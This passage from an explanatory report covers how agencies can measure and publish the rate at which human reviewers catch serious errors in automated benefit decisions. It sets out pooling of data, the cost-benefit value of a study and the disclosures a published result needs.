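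### Pooling years or institutions

An agency that can't afford a large study in one year could spread it over several. This works if the software, staff and caseload stay much the same. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of serious errors in each of the first two years and 50% in the third, after a software update. With equal numbers of errors each year, the pooled rate is 70%, which doesn't match any year's rate and hides the decline. The agency should publish each year's counts as well as the total, and start a new series after a major change.

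Small organisations may have to pool data with others. Colorado's law has no minimum size, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, so it can cover a firm making only 5,000 automated decisions a year. At the benefits agency's error rate, that firm would have about 10 serious errors a year. Even if experts checked every decision, the firm could not tell much from so few errors about how well its review process generally works.

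Suppose ten agencies of similar size each check 4,000 random decisions and each find about 8 serious errors. If their capture rates are all 70%, the pooled estimate has a margin of error of 10 points. If their true rates instead vary around an average of 70% with a standard deviation of 14 points, the margin grows to about 13 points. The pooled estimate might be good enough for a national policy, but an eleventh agency could learn little from it, because its own capture rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to nearly 100%.

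The agencies couldn't easily tell which situation they were in, because with 8 errors each, chance alone would spread their results by about 16 points, more than the real differences. They would need other evidence, such as whether they use the same software, give reviewers similar caseloads and handle similar claims. Laux and Ruschemeier's point about who controls working conditions is relevant because organisations with identical software can still give reviewers very different amounts of time.

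A shared protocol removes differences in the agencies' results that come from how they measure. All the agencies need the same definition of a serious error, the same fact-finding methods and the same rule for settling disagreements. If nine agencies telephone claimants and the tenth only rereads files, the tenth will find fewer missed errors and appear to have the best reviewers.

Inserted errors are easier to pool. A software supplier could prepare one set, have experts confirm it once and offer it to all its customers. Each customer would still have to adapt the cases to its own records and report its own result.

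### When a study is worth its cost

A study has financial value only if its result could change a decision. Suppose the agency is considering a second reviewer for every upheld decision. At ten minutes each, this would cost about $2.2 million a year and catch half of the errors that the first reviewer missed. Suppose also that each missed error does $40,000 of harm to a claimant, and that the first reviewers catch either 90% or 50% of the 400 serious errors:

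| | First reviewers catch 90% | First reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors per year | 40 | 200 |
| Harm that a second reviewer prevents | $0.8 million | $4.0 million |
| Cost of second review | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Net benefit | −$1.4 million | +$1.8 million |

Managers believe there is a 70% chance that the capture rate is 90% and a 30% chance that it is 50%. The expected net benefit of adding second reviewers is 0.7 × (−1.4) + 0.3 × 1.8 = −$0.44 million a year, so without a study they will not add them. If the capture rate is actually 50%, that decision costs claimants and the agency together $1.8 million a year.

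With a perfect study, the agency would add the second check only when it was worthwhile. The agency would gain an average of 0.3 × $1.8 million, or $540,000, a year. If the result remained useful for three years, the study would be worth $1.62 million.

Real studies sometimes give the wrong answer. If a study has a chance e of doing so in either case, its value per year is:

0.3 × (1 − e) × $1.8 million − 0.7 × e × $1.4 million

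Suppose the $50,000 test is wrong 25% of the time, mainly because its errors may be unrepresentative, and the $500,000 study is wrong 10% of the time. Over three years, the test is worth $480,000 and the study about $1.16 million. Subtracting their costs leaves gains of $430,000 and about $660,000, so the $500,000 study is the best choice. The $5 million study can't be worth its cost for this decision, because even perfect information is worth only $1.62 million. It might be worth its cost if several agencies faced the same choice and could rely on its result.

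These conclusions depend heavily on how much harm each error is assumed to cause. If the agency counted only the $1,000 of staff time spent correcting each error, a second reviewer would save it at most $100,000 a year and would never be worth $2.2 million. No study could change the agency's decision, so all three would be worth nothing to it. The value of a study depends almost entirely on counting the harm to claimants, so a regulator or legislature that cares about that harm may have to require the study or pay for it.

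### What a published result must state

An outsider needs enough information to recalculate the capture rate and judge how much to trust it. For the $5 million study, the agency could publish this table:

| Group | Decisions | Experts reviewed | Chance of selection | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned | 4,000 | 1,400 | 35% | 98 |
| Riskiest 5% of upheld | 9,800 | 2,900 | 29.6% | 25 |
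| Other upheld | 186,200 | 8,200 | 4.4% | 2 |

Dividing each error count by its chance of selection gives about 280 caught errors and 130 missed ones, for a capture rate of 68%. Two cases account for 45 of the estimated missed errors, and if one of them was a sound decision, the capture rate would be 72%. Nobody outside the agency could have known this if it had published only "68%, based on 12,500 expert reviews".

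The agency should also describe the reference review when it reports the result. It should state whether experts gathered new facts or reread the file, whether they knew the earlier decisions, and how often they disagreed. It should also report how many of the apparent errors the panel rejected and what share of known errors the experts recognised. If nobody tested the experts on known errors, the agency should say so.

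The agency should report the confidence interval along with the method used to calculate it and any rule for stopping the study early. It should also define a serious error and give the false-alarm rate and the dates and software version that the sample covers. For a test with inserted errors, it should report how many of each kind were inserted, where the cases came from and what share of reviewers' work they made up, instead of the chances of selection.

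Publishing these figures would reveal little about how the algorithm works. Crenshaw warns that disclosing individual scores could help people reverse-engineer a company's model, but a table of error counts by group does not include those scores.
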